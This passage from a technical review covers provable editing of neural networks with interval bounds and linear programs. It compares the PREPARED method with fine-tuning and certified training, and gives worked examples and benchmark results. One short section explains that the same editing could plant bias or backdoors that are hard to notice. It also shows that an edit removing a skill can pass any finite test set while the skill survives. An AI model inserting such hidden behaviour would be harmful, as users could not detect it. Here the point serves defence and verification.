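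A large enough region can include other wordings. For an even smaller transformer, Uddin and colleagues enclosed all possible token sequences in one region by allowing every mixture of token embeddings. The solver could prove claims about sequences of six tokens, but at eight tokens the region was too loose for a proof, even in the smallest network they tried.

### Properties with no numerical definition

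PREPARED requires the allowed outputs to be written as inequalities. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that this may be difficult or impossible for some notions of safety, and give chatbots built on large language models as an example. An inequality can bound the score of an aircraft advisory, but no known set of inequalities on a chatbot's outputs separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

Uddin and colleagues say their own proofs have the same limit. The skills they removed, such as telling whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, have exact definitions. But people disagree about whether a given reply is harmful, and no program can settle every case.

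Tao and Thakur see some promise in simpler substitute properties and in learning properties from data. For instance, a second network could score replies for harmfulness, and the edit could keep that score below a threshold. The proof would then cover only the score, so the edited model could still produce a harmful reply if the second network gave it a low score.

Even a precise rule may be wrong, like the aircraft rule whose violations Katz and colleagues later judged acceptable. An editing method would have enforced the rule anyway, perhaps making the network less accurate elsewhere.

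### Harmful properties

The linear program works the same way whatever its bounds are for. Tao and Thakur warn that people could use their method to add malicious behaviour, including bias and backdoors (hidden responses to particular inputs), as well as to remove it. For example, a lender could require low credit scores for every applicant whose data fall in a certain range, and would get a proof that the edited network gives all of them low scores.

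Minimising the change could make such an edit harder to notice, because the network may behave almost normally on other inputs. Anyone who receives an edited network with a proof should therefore find out which property the proof covers, and repeat the check on the hardware and software that will run the network.

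## When the program has no solution or changes too much

The linear program accepts only edits that interval bounds can prove correct. It may therefore have no solution even when a valid edit exists, or return a much larger edit than necessary.

### The constant-output edit

A single interval property of a ReLU network always has at least one solution if the parameters can move any distance. One solution sets every editable weight and bias to 0, except the last layer's biases, which it sets to the midpoints of the target bounds. The limits of every hidden unit in the edited layers are then 0, whatever the value of c, and both limits of each output equal the midpoint of its target bounds. This network gives the same output for every input.

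Finding a solution therefore does not show that the edited network is still useful. Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 problems from the 2022 verification competition, each with one network and one property that it violated, and the method solved all of them. A network with constant outputs would usually have satisfied the property too. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so how well the edited networks still performed is unknown. Minimising the change does make a constant network unlikely, because erasing a whole layer is usually a large change.

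Limits on the parameter changes can rule out the constant edit. In the worked example, the two-unit network has inputs in [1, 2], a target of [0, 1.5] and c = 1. If no parameter may change by more than 0.5, the program is infeasible, because it requires the two weights to fall by 1.5 in total and they can fall by only 1. Yet lowering w₁ by 0.25 satisfies the property within this limit.

The rule for tanh can also make a program infeasible. Suppose editing starts before a single tanh unit that feeds the output through a frozen weight of 1. If the line touches the curve at x = 1, the upper limit is at least 0.42u + 0.342 and the lower limit is at most 0.42l − 0.342, so the computed interval is at least 0.68 wide. The program then has no solution for a narrower target, even though setting the unit's input weight to 0 would make the true output constant. A line that touches the curve at 0 avoids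 this.

"Infeasible" thus means that no edit of the chosen parameters satisfies the relaxed constraints. Proving that no edit exists would require solving the exact problem, which Wurm places in complexity classes with no known fast algorithms.

### Conflicts between properties

The constant edit no longer works when two regions need different outputs. If the regions overlap but their target bounds do not, no network can satisfy both properties. If the regions are separate, whether an edit can satisfy both depends on the frozen layers.

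Frozen layers can map two input regions to the same values. Suppose a frozen unit computes max(x, 0), and the output must be at most 0 for x in [−2, −1] and at least 1 for x in [−0.5, 0]. The unit gives 0 throughout both regions, so no change to later layers can separate them. If the first layer can be edited too, changing the unit to max(2x + 2, 0) meets both bounds, because it gives 0 on the first region and at least 1 on the second.

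In other cases the frozen layers keep the regions apart but the boxes around their values overlap. Let two frozen units compute

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂ + 1, 0),

with x₂ between 0 and 1. The output must be at most 0 when x₁ is in [0, 1] and at least 1 when x₁ is in [1.5, 2.5]. A last layer that computes h₁ + h₂ − 3 meets both requirements, because this equals 2x₁ − 2. But the program works with boxes. In the first region both units lie in [0, 2], and in the second both lie in [1.5, 3.5]. The point h₁ = h₂ = 2 belongs to both boxes, and its output would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. The program is infeasible even though the limits on each unit are exact.

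Tao and Thakur also tried to enforce all of a network's properties at once, and succeeded on 62 of 66 problems. Three of the four failures were in the collins_rul_cnn benchmark, which had only three such problems. All 27 single-property edits on that benchmark had succeeded. This is consistent with a conflict between properties, but they do not report whether these programs were infeasible or ran past the one-hour limit.

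### The gap between the smallest relaxed edit and the smallest true edit

Tao and Thakur prove that the outputs stay within the set bounds, but not that the change is the smallest possible. Proving minimality would also require showing that no valid edit outside the program is smaller.

A valid edit can exist that is smaller than the one the program finds. For example, if the two-unit network's target is [0, 2] instead of [0, 1.5], no edit is needed, because the network's output on [1, 2] is x. But its computed interval is [0, 3], so the program still changes the weights. With c = 1, the width of that interval is w₁ + w₂, which has to fall from 3 to 2. The smallest change that satisfies the program gives w₁ = 4/3 and w₂ = 2/3, a total change of 1. The edited network computes ⅔x, so every output in the region drops by a third unnecessarily.

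The gap has no upper limit. With w₁ = 101 and w₂ = 100, the network still computes x, but the sum of the two weights now has to fall from 201 to 2, a change of 199. If each parameter may change by at most 10, as in most of Tao and Thakur's experiments, the program is infeasible even though the network needs no edit. Large weights that cancel each other cause this, and one can hope that trained networks contain less extreme examples.

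A larger change to the weights may also be the better edit. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 in the original network keeps the output equal to x for every positive input and makes the interval limits exact, at [1, 2]. This edit has an objective value of 2, so with c = 1 the optimal solution is instead the edit with a value of 1, which alters the function. With c = 0, the larger edit happens to be optimal.

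A complete verifier can help avoid some of this waste. Properties that it proves before the edit can be left out of the program, then verified again afterwards in case the edit has broken any. The edited parameters can also be moved part of the way back to their old values, as long as the verifier can still prove the property. For the target [0, 1.5], going halfway back from the edit with c = 1 gives w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.75. The network then computes 0.75x, the same function as the smallest true edit, and the total change falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Interval bounds could not certify this network, because they put its output in [0, 2.25]. These steps require several runs of a verifier whose worst-case running time is exponential.

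### What interval analysis cannot prove

Choosing different weights can tighten interval bounds, but only within limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers a data set of three points on a line. The output should be negative at −2 and 2, and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of any radius r below 1 around them do not overlap.

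The function 1 − |x| has the right sign on all these intervals. A network can compute it as

1 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0).

On [−r, r] each unit lies in [0, r], so interval analysis gives a lower limit of 1 − 2r for the output. The true minimum is 1 − r. At r = 0.6 the computed limit is −0.2, and the proof fails.

Mirman and colleagues prove that every other feed-forward ReLU network fails too. Whatever the network's size or shape, interval analysis can't prove that its output has the right signs on all the intervals with r below 1. Suppose it could for some network. That network's output would be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both points. Their central theorem, which covers networks that give the same output at different inputs, then implies that the computed limits for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 include 0. Interval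 analysis therefore can't prove that the output is positive there, which contradicts the assumption.

The contradiction arises only if the radii can be arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem implies that no single network works for every radius, and that proofs become harder to obtain as regions with opposite requirements approach each other. It does not rule out a solution to an editing problem, whose regions are fixed, for example at r = 0.9.

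Another of their theorems applies to fixed regions, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, their required outputs alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must give the correct sign everywhere within a distance α of each point. For any α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up), however many hidden units the network has. With α = 0.5, interval analysis fails for nine or more points, even though neighbouring regions are one unit apart.

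For such a network, PREPARED's program has no solution no matter which layer editing starts at, because any solution would be a network that interval analysis could prove correct. Valid networks do exist, however. For any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues construct one with a single hidden layer by adding up triangular bumps, one per point.

### What suitable networks can achieve

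An earlier result by Baader, Mirman and Vechev, in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), seems to suggest the opposite. They proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in that region.

Both results hold. For 1 − |x| and r = 0.9, the true minimum on [−0.9, 0.9] is 0.1, so a network with tolerance δ = 0.05 has a provably positive output there. At r = 0.99 the minimum is 0.01, so δ must be below 0.01. Baader and colleagues cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build each slice from local bumps on a grid, so a smaller δ requires more slices and generally a finer grid.

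Editing lacks this freedom because it keeps the architecture and changes the weights of only one layer. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but that network may be far larger than the given one, and editing may not produce it. Baader and colleagues similarly conclude that if training does not find a provable network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

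In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and ELU. They also found that the known constructions of such networks grow exponentially with the size of the function's domain, and that under a standard complexity assumption no efficient construction exists, even when starting from a robust network.

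Suppose a fast procedure could turn any network into one with nearly the same outputs and tight interval limits. Interval analysis of the new network would then quickly give the approximate range of the old one. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the outputs lie between 0 and 1, approximating this range to within any tolerance below ½ is harder than the NP-complete problems, again under that assumption. A polynomial-time method such as PREPARED therefore can't be expected to find a provable version of every network that has one.

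### Splitting the region

Interval bounds are tighter on smaller boxes, so splitting the input region into pieces can reduce the edit or make an infeasible program feasible. Each piece is treated as a separate property, with the same unknown weights.

Split [1, 2] at 1.5 in the two-unit network, with the target [0, 1.5] and c = 1. If the biases stay at 0, the four conditions are

On [1, 1.5], the constraints are 1.5w₁ − w₂ ≤ 1.5 and w₁ − 1.5w₂ ≥ 0. On [1.5, 2], they are 2w₁ − 1.5w₂ ≤ 1.5 and 1.5w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0.

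With the original weights, the left side of the third condition is 2.5, so it has to fall by 1. Lowering w₁ by 0.5 achieves this and satisfies the other three conditions. No edit with a smaller total change is enough, because changing any parameter by 1 lowers the left side by at most 2. Splitting therefore cuts the total change from 1.5 to 0.5. It also gives a solution to the previously unsolvable program in which no parameter could change by more than 0.5.

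With n ≥ 2 equal pieces, the total change is 0.25 + 1/(2n), which is 0.375 for four pieces and 0.3 for ten. It approaches the true minimum of 0.25 as n grows. For the target [0, 2], the unnecessary change is 1/(2n), which shrinks but never reaches zero because the true maximum lies exactly on the bound.

The table compares these edits with edits that start at the output layer, all with c = 1.

| Program | Change for [0, 1.5] | Output on [1, 2] | Change for [0, 2] | Output on [1, 2] |
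|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1.5 | 0.5x | 1 | 0.67x |
| Output layer | 1 | 0.5x | 0.67 | 0.67x |
| First layer, split at 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5x | 0.25 | 0.75x |
| Output layer, split at 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5x | 0.125 | 0.75x |
| Smallest true edit, first layer | 0.25 | 0.75x | 0 | x |

For the target [0, 1.5], all four programs produce the same function on the region. Splitting the region once reduces the change to the weights by at least two thirds but does not improve the outputs. Splitting it into four pieces does improve them, giving an output of 0.625x when editing starts at the first layer.

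Splitting also resolves the conflict between the two overlapping boxes. Cutting the range of x₂ into three equal slices gives h₁ + h₂ a computed upper limit of 3⅓ on every slice of the first region and a computed lower limit of 3⅔ in the second. A last layer that computes 3h₁ + 3h₂ − 10 then satisfies both properties.

The cost lies in the number of pieces. Each one repeats all the constraints, which for the digit classifier with 100 hidden units means 314,120 per piece when editing starts at the first layer. Halving every coordinate of a box gives 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image, as many as the box has corners. With image inputs, one can split only a few coordinates. (ProRepair, another provable repair method, chooses its splits automatically.)

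### Changing the program

Starting at a later layer leaves fewer layers where interval errors can build up. In the table, this reduces the change by a third to a half. But it also leaves fewer parameters to adjust, and the frozen layers may already have merged regions that need different outputs.

Tightening the limits on the frozen layers takes only extra verifier time, and it halved the change in the earlier example where one more weight followed the frozen two-unit network. Tighter limits on individual units cannot help when the problem is that the units depend on each other, as in the example of the overlapping boxes.

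An edit of the last layer can account for that dependence. ProF does so with linear inequalities. It replaces the worst case they allow with unknown multipliers, one for each inequality, much as REASSURE does. Ma and colleagues prove that the best edit found this way is never larger than the best one found with interval limits.

In their example, the output y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ must never be negative, but it falls as low as −0.6. Using interval limits changes the last layer by a total of about 0.129. Using the linear inequalities reduces the total to about 0.098, and the smallest change to that layer that meets this requirement is 0.075.

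This approach makes the program larger. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 units before the last layer, each output needs 3,536 multipliers per region, compared with 200 unknowns for interval limits. ProF also uses whole-number unknowns, but only because its fairness rule requires the decisions in a region to be either all positive or all negative. For interval targets, the same approach would give an ordinary linear program.

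Choosing a better c takes only a few more runs of the solver. Each new run uses c = 1 for every unit whose input has a positive lower limit under the previous edit, and c = 0 for the others. The previous edit still satisfies the new program, so the total change cannot rise. Starting from c = 0, the totals for the two-unit network and the target [0, 1.5] are 2.25, 1.875 and 1.5. In larger networks the process may stop before it reaches the best combination of c values.

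If all of this fails, the remaining option is to retrain and try again. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, also leave retraining until last in a related task. Their systems have a controller and a barrier certificate, a function whose sign proves that the system never enters an unsafe region. When a new obstacle appears, they first try to repair the certificate near the obstacle with a linear program. If that is not enough, they also adjust the controller. If that fails too, they retrain both, but only in the affected region.

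This procedure succeeded every time on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, taking tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The controllers' performance fell by 16.2% on average. Lv and colleagues verify each repair before accepting it, so the guarantee holds whichever stage produced it.

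## How editing differs from fine-tuning, in principle and in tests

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network, usually on a small set of new examples. It searches for parameters that minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on those examples:

minimise loss(N(x₁; θ′), y₁) + … + loss(N(xₙ; θ′), yₙ).

Fine-tuning uses example pairs, each with an input xᵢ and the output yᵢ it should have. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Interval editing instead minimises the distance from the old parameters, under the constraint that the outputs stay within the set bounds for every input in the region.

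### A loss on samples and a constraint on a region

A loss can include a target bound. DL2, a method for training networks with logical constraints, turns a requirement such as y ≤ 1.5 into the penalty max(y − 1.5, 0), which is zero exactly when the requirement holds. But the training program can calculate this penalty only at particular inputs.

The two-unit network from the worked example computes x for inputs in [1, 2], and its output must lie in [0, 1.5]. If it is fine-tuned on the inputs 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, only 1.75 violates the bound and adds to the penalty. Very small gradient steps change all five parameters until the output at 1.75 has fallen to 1.5, and the network then computes about 0.904x − 0.082. Training stops because the penalty is now zero, but the output at x = 2 is about 1.73, and every input above 1.75 still violates the bound.

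The linear program cannot return such a network, because it either yields weights that satisfy the property throughout the region or has no solution. However, its edit here is larger than necessary. Its best edit (starting at the first layer, with c = 1) changes the parameters by a total of 1.5, although 0.25 would be enough. Fine-tuning changed them by 0.18, which was too little.

Fine-tuning needs examples, and usually some of the old training data so that the network keeps what it has learned. It works on almost any architecture, but someone has to choose a learning rate, a stopping point and the layers to train. Editing needs no examples, but it does require a property written as inequalities, a bounding tool that can handle the frozen layers, and a sound rule for each type of layer it edits.

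### No finite set of tests can certify a bound

More testing would have exposed the fault in the two-unit network, but it could not have proved the repaired network free of faults. Uddin and colleagues prove this for edits that remove a skill. They define a skill as present wherever a particular output is positive, and as removed from a region if that output is at most 0 for every input there. This is an interval property with an upper target bound of 0.

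They prove that for any finite set of test inputs and any share δ of the region, however small, there is an edited network that passes every test but keeps the skill on infinitely many inputs, which together make up less than δ of the region. A second skill, which the edit was supposed to preserve, is intact everywhere, so even a proof that it was preserved would not reveal that the first skill remains.

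The proof constructs such a network from three ReLU units. Suppose the region is [0, 1] and the test inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. None of them lies between 0.51 and 0.59. The three units compute

tent(x) = 50 · [max(x − 0.51, 0) − 2 · max(x − 0.55, 0) + max(x − 0.59, 0)].

This function is 0 up to x = 0.51, where the first unit switches on and raises the slope to 50. The function reaches 2 at x = 0.55, where the second unit switches on and changes the slope to −50. It is back to 0 at x = 0.59, where the third unit returns the slope to 0, and it stays at 0 after that.

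If the edited network's output is tent(x) − 1, it equals −1 at all eleven test inputs, so the skill appears to be gone in every test. But the output is positive between 0.53 and 0.57, and the skill survives there. Adding more tests narrows the gaps between test inputs, but a narrower tent can fit into any gap. If the network has several inputs, the tent can depend on the first one alone, because finitely many tests always leave a gap between first coordinates.

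Uddin and colleagues turn this into an edit by starting with a network that contains both the tent and a main group of units that produces the skill. The edit deletes the main group and leaves the tent.

Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help if the procedure is deterministic. Suppose such a procedure accepts a network from which an edit has removed the skill. We can add a tent to this network in a gap between the tested inputs, tall enough to push the output above 0. The new network gives the same outputs at all the tested inputs, so the procedure runs the same tests and accepts it too. Any deterministic procedure that accepts at least one correct edit will therefore also accept a faulty one.

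Random tests may have only a very small chance of finding the surviving skill. If the skill survives on a share δ of the region, m independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. In the three ordinarily trained networks whose edits had failed in this way, two million random inputs never hit the surviving skill, so its share of the input space is below about 1.5 in a million, with 95% confidence. A thousand random tests would miss a share that small at least 99.85% of the time.

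The theorem covers only black-box tests, which check outputs without using the weights. The tent has to be steep to fit between the tests, and that steepness can be detected from the weights. If an analysis of the weights proved that the slope never exceeded 10, the eleven tests would be enough, because every input is within 0.05 of a test and the output could not rise above −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The theorem also doesn't establish how often fine-tuning produces such networks. Uddin and colleagues found the three failures in networks with four or five inputs, and found none in a further 160 networks with two or three inputs.

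### Fine-tuning until a verifier accepts

A verifier reads the weights, so the theorem does not apply to it. One can therefore fine-tune a network, run a verifier, and repeat both steps until the verifier proves the property. The final network has the same kind of guarantee as an edited one.

In the two-unit example, a verifier would return x = 2 as a counterexample. Adding this input to the training set and running a second round of small gradient steps gives a network that computes about 0.822x − 0.144. Its outputs on [1, 2] range from 0.68 to 1.5, so the property holds. The total change is 0.32, close to the minimum of 0.25 and far below the linear program's 1.5. Interval bounds cannot certify this network, because they put its upper limit at about 2.6, but a verifier with tighter bounds can. This approach can therefore find networks that PREPARED has to reject.

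The loop of verifying the network and correcting counterexamples takes an unpredictable amount of time. Correcting one counterexample may create another, and each call to a complete verifier may be slow. The loop may never end, even when a valid edit exists.

Tao and Thakur found no efficient earlier method for the general editing problem, so they built loops of this kind to compare with PREPARED. In each epoch (one pass through the examples), the loop updates the network and searches for inputs that violate the property. It calls the verifier only when the search finds none, because searching takes much less computation than proving the property. To protect accuracy, they usually trained only some layers, and they penalised changes to the parameters and to the outputs at sampled inputs.

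They tried four ways of updating the network:

- DL2 searches for violations and lowers the penalty at the inputs it finds.
- APRNN edits the network so that it is provably correct at the violating inputs. New violations may then appear elsewhere.
- SABR calculates interval bounds on a small box around a difficult input and lowers a loss based on those bounds.
- STAPS combines SABR with a method that computes interval bounds for the first part of the network and searches for the worst case in the rest.

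SABR and STAPS come from certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can handle.

### Certified training

Certified training replaces the loss at each training image with the worst loss anywhere in a small box around it. Calculating the worst loss exactly is as hard as verification, so methods estimate it. Adversarial training searches the box for an input with a high loss, and its estimate can be too low because the search may miss the worst input. Interval bound propagation gives an estimate that is never too low but may be much too high. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that interval bound propagation takes little compute and is differentiable, and that most certified training relies on it.

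In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) reports on a CIFAR10 classifier adversarially trained against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. It classified 88.23% of test images correctly, and 73.26% remained correct under a standard set of attacks. But a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could prove only 1.2% of a 500-image sample robust. For most images, neither an attack nor a proof succeeded. Training on interval bounds alone makes proofs easy but lowers ordinary accuracy.

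Current methods combine the two estimates. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input),

where α is between 0 and 1. SABR gets a similar effect by shrinking the box. A low value of such a loss proves nothing by itself, because the combination can be lower than the true worst case. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out, the best recent methods optimise unsound approximations, so the guarantee has to come from a verifier after training.

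In 2026, two methods improved results by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's method trains a second network to imitate the teacher's internal values while lowering a loss that includes interval bounds. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, and the share of test images that were provably correct throughout their boxes from 63.51% to 64.43%. Melis and colleagues train the second network to imitate the teacher's final outputs instead. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised the provably correct share by up to 5.40 percentage points over imitating internal values.

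Some of the progress reported before then may reflect tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods with the same budget and compared them over the whole trade-off between ordinary and provable accuracy. An older method gained nearly 6% in ordinary accuracy over its best published result. At the larger radius of 8/255, they found that performance had barely improved since the first interval-based methods. They also found that researchers commonly tuned their methods on the test set, which inflates the results. (They did so too, for comparability, and showed that tuning on separate images gave worse results every time.)

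Certified training cannot replace editing when the bounds must hold over particular regions, because it raises the share of inputs for which a proof succeeds without letting the user choose those inputs. It can still prepare a network for editing, because it favours weights that give tight interval bounds.

### The verification-competition problems

Tao and Thakur's largest test used 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. In each of 423 problems, a method had ten minutes to make a network satisfy one property it violated. In another 66, the method had an hour to make a network satisfy all its properties together. They compared PREPARED with the DL2 and APRNN loops, using the competition's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN. They left out SABR and STAPS, whose implementations handle only local robustness.

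| Problems | Total | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All properties | 66 | 62 | 45 | 48 |
| All properties, ACAS Xu only | 42 | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| All properties, other benchmarks | 24 | 20 | 7 | 8 |

PREPARED took under ten seconds on most problems and never more than 45 seconds on a single property. It was usually ten to more than a hundred times faster than the loops.

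The 423 successes show that the method is fast and works on many architectures, but not that the edited networks were still useful. Nobody measured accuracy, and a network with constant outputs would usually have counted as a success too. The joint problems are a better test because different regions can require different outputs.

The baselines' scores on single properties are probably too low. The DL2 loop solved none of the 47 single-property ACAS Xu problems but 38 of the 42 joint ones. A network that satisfies all its properties also satisfies each of them separately, so these 38 networks also solve at least 38 single-property problems. The APRNN loop solved 5 of the 47 single-property problems and 40 of the 42 joint ones. The joint runs had six times as much time, and DL2 processed 256 examples at a time instead of 32. Either difference could explain the gap. Counting the joint solutions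 would raise the totals to at least 223 for DL2 and 152 for APRNN. PREPARED would still solve far more problems, and much faster.

### Image classifiers

The image experiments did measure accuracy. The edit had to make a CIFAR10 classifier with 17.2 million parameters correct throughout boxes of radius 0.5/255 around fifty foggy images, all of which it had misclassified. Accuracy on 200 corrupted variants of these images measures how well each correction generalised. "Provable accuracy" in the table is the share of ordinary test images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout their boxes.

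| Method on CIFAR10 | Boxes proved | Accuracy | Provable accuracy | Variants correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | 75.77% | – | – |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.25% | 71.45% | 189 of 200 | 88 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 of 50 | 73.59% | 70.42% | 197 of 200 | 4,780 s |
| SABR with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.10% | 52.72% | 200 of 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.38% | 54.26% | 197 of 200 | 15 s |
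| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 78.96% | 75.14% | 113 of 200 | 20 s |

PREPARED kept the most accuracy of the four methods that guaranteed all fifty boxes. It still lost a considerable four percentage points, or about 400 fewer correct answers on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR10 test set. SABR and STAPS were faster than PREPARED but lost about 22 points. DL2 came closest to PREPARED, finishing 1.7 points below it. DL2 also classified eight more variants correctly than PREPARED, but it took 80 minutes.

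The second experiment used a classifier with 51.9 million parameters for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and boxes twice as wide.

| Method on TinyImageNet | Boxes proved | Accuracy | Provable accuracy | Variants correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 of 50 | 28.85% | 20.46% | – | – |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 28.16% | 16.80% | 149 of 200 | 663 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 47 of 50 | 22.83% | 15.06% | 190 of 200 | 14,400 s (limit) |
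| SABR with verifier | 50 of 50 | 20.24% | 13.38% | 192 of 200 | 230 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 of 50 | 20.84% | 13.14% | 191 of 200 | 112 s |
| APRNN | 12 of 50 | 28.75% | 18.61% | 115 of 200 | 417 s |

Here PREPARED lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, but its edit generalised much less well than fine-tuning. About a quarter of the variants were still wrong, compared with about one in twenty for the three fine-tuning loops. One likely reason is that PREPARED changed only the last layer, while the loops trained the last three layers and could adjust the features the network extracts from a foggy image. Tao and Thakur argue that generalisation counts only if the network remains accurate overall. This objection is fair for SABR on CIFAR10 but weaker for DL2.

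Two details of the design may have favoured PREPARED. First, both classifiers came from the project that introduced SABR, whose training favours tight interval bounds. An ordinarily trained network would probably have looser bounds at the last layer and need a larger edit. Second, the SABR baseline may have been trained with too large a radius. Tao and Thakur searched over its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings, but took the rest from SABR's original training runs, which used a radius of 2/255 for CIFAR10. They don't make clear whether they kept that radius. If they did, the baseline had to meet its requirement over a radius four times as large as necessary, which would explain some of its lost accuracy.

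### A language model and a model of mantle flow

For text, Tao and Thakur edited a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences with 84.07% accuracy. The model had to keep the correct label when the numbers representing a sentence changed within a set radius. They used only sentences that the verifier DeepT could process, which left 66 at a radius of 0.0001 and 26 at 0.0005.

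| Method on BERT | Proved at 0.0001 | Accuracy | Time | Proved at 0.0005 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 66 of 66 | 83.52% | 981 s | 26 of 26 | 82.42% | 326 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 52 of 66 | 82.97% | 12,108 s | 23 of 26 | 79.67% | 5,610 s |
| APRNN | 61 of 66 | 83.47% | 6 s | 23 of 26 | 81.32% | 5 s |

The task was smaller than these totals suggest, because DeepT could already prove most of the sentences before any edit. At the smaller radius it had proved 60, and PREPARED added six. At the larger radius PREPARED added one or two, depending on whether the starting count was 25, as in the paper's table, or 24, as in its text.

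After fine-tuning with DL2, DeepT proved fewer sentences robust than before. DeepT is incomplete, so some of those it no longer proved may still be robust. The drop may also occur because DL2 lowers the loss at particular inputs, which doesn't necessarily tighten the bounds that DeepT calculates, whereas PREPARED's constraints apply to the bounds themselves.

The mantle-flow experiment combined training with editing. Tao and Thakur simulated 150 time steps of a rising plume and divided them equally among training, validation and testing. They trained a small network by ordinary gradient descent and then used PREPARED to impose conservation of mass and the boundary condition on the convex hull of the training inputs. They compared this with training alone, with DL2 penalties during training, and with an APRNN edit at the training inputs only.

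| Method on mantle flow | Relative error | Mass-conservation error | Boundary error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.26% | 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.586 | 395 s |
| Training with DL2 penalties | 1.59% | 1.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.08 | 14,674 s |
| Training, then APRNN | 0.50% | 5.57 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 s |
| Training, then PREPARED | 0.50% | 1.42 × 10⁻¹² | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 684 s |

PREPARED reduced the mass-conservation error to the level of the simulation data, but it nearly doubled the error in the predicted flow. DL2's penalty for breaking the physical laws unexpectedly made violations about ten times worse than training without a penalty, which suggests that this baseline was poorly tuned or had not finished learning. The comparison with training alone is therefore more informative.

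### Choosing between them

Tao and Thakur ran all of these experiments themselves and built the fine-tuning loops that PREPARED outperformed. Their code is not public. They report no error bars, saying that PREPARED is deterministic. But training with DL2, SABR or STAPS normally depends on random choices such as the order of the examples, so another run could give different figures for these baselines.

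*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent evidence, though it did not test PREPARED. It compared 16 ways of correcting image classifiers on five data sets, measuring accuracy on new images without requiring guarantees. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole network raised accuracy by 0.17% on average, while methods that changed particular layers lowered it by 0.50%. The layer-based methods were REASSURE and one that uses a verifier to search for minimal changes, and neither worked on all five data sets. Fine-tuning is a better choice than editing for improving accuracy on new images. It is also the only one of the two that can be used when nobody can write the requirement as inequalities.

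PREPARED is the natural method to try first when a guarantee is necessary. It takes seconds or minutes, needs no training data, and in these tests kept more accuracy than any other method that met the full requirement. It is most suitable when there are a few well-defined regions and the network's last layers can separate them.

Fine-tuning with a verifier is worth its longer and less predictable running time when the linear program has no solution or changes too much. It may also be better when the correction should carry over to similar inputs outside the region, as with the foggy images. But it requires a verifier that can prove the property once it holds, and the BERT results show what can happen when the verifier is incomplete.

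Fine-tuning and editing can also be used in sequence, as in the mantle-flow experiment. Fine-tuning comes first, because training after the edit would invalidate the proof. In the foggy-image task, one could fine-tune on many corrupted images to make the network handle fog better, then edit the last layer to guarantee the required outputs on the boxes that still fail. The edit would probably be smaller than one made to the original network, though Tao and Thakur did not test this combination on images.

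## Other ways to guarantee behaviour over a region

The simplest way to keep a network's outputs within bounds leaves the weights alone and corrects each output after the network has computed it.

### Clamping the output

Clamping replaces any output below the lower bound L with L and any output above the upper bound U with U:

clamp(y) = min(max(y, L), U).

Clamping the output y to [L, U] keeps it within bounds for every input, inside the region or outside it, and needs no solver or verifier. Comparing two numbers involves no rounding, so the guarantee also holds in the running program, provided that the stored values of L and U are exact. Two extra ReLU units can apply the clamp inside the network, because it equals L + max(y − L, 0) − max(y − U, 0), but adding them changes the architecture, so this is not a weight edit.

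The two-unit network computes x on [1, 2], and its output must lie in [0, 1.5]. Clamping leaves the output at x up to 1.5 and holds it at 1.5 for larger x. It changes only the outputs that were out of bounds, and by no more than necessary. The linear program's edit with c = 1 halves every output, and even the smallest true edit turns x into 0.75x. Clamping also can't make a prediction less accurate if the correct output lies within the bounds, because moving an out-of-bounds output to the nearest bound brings it closer to every value in the interval.

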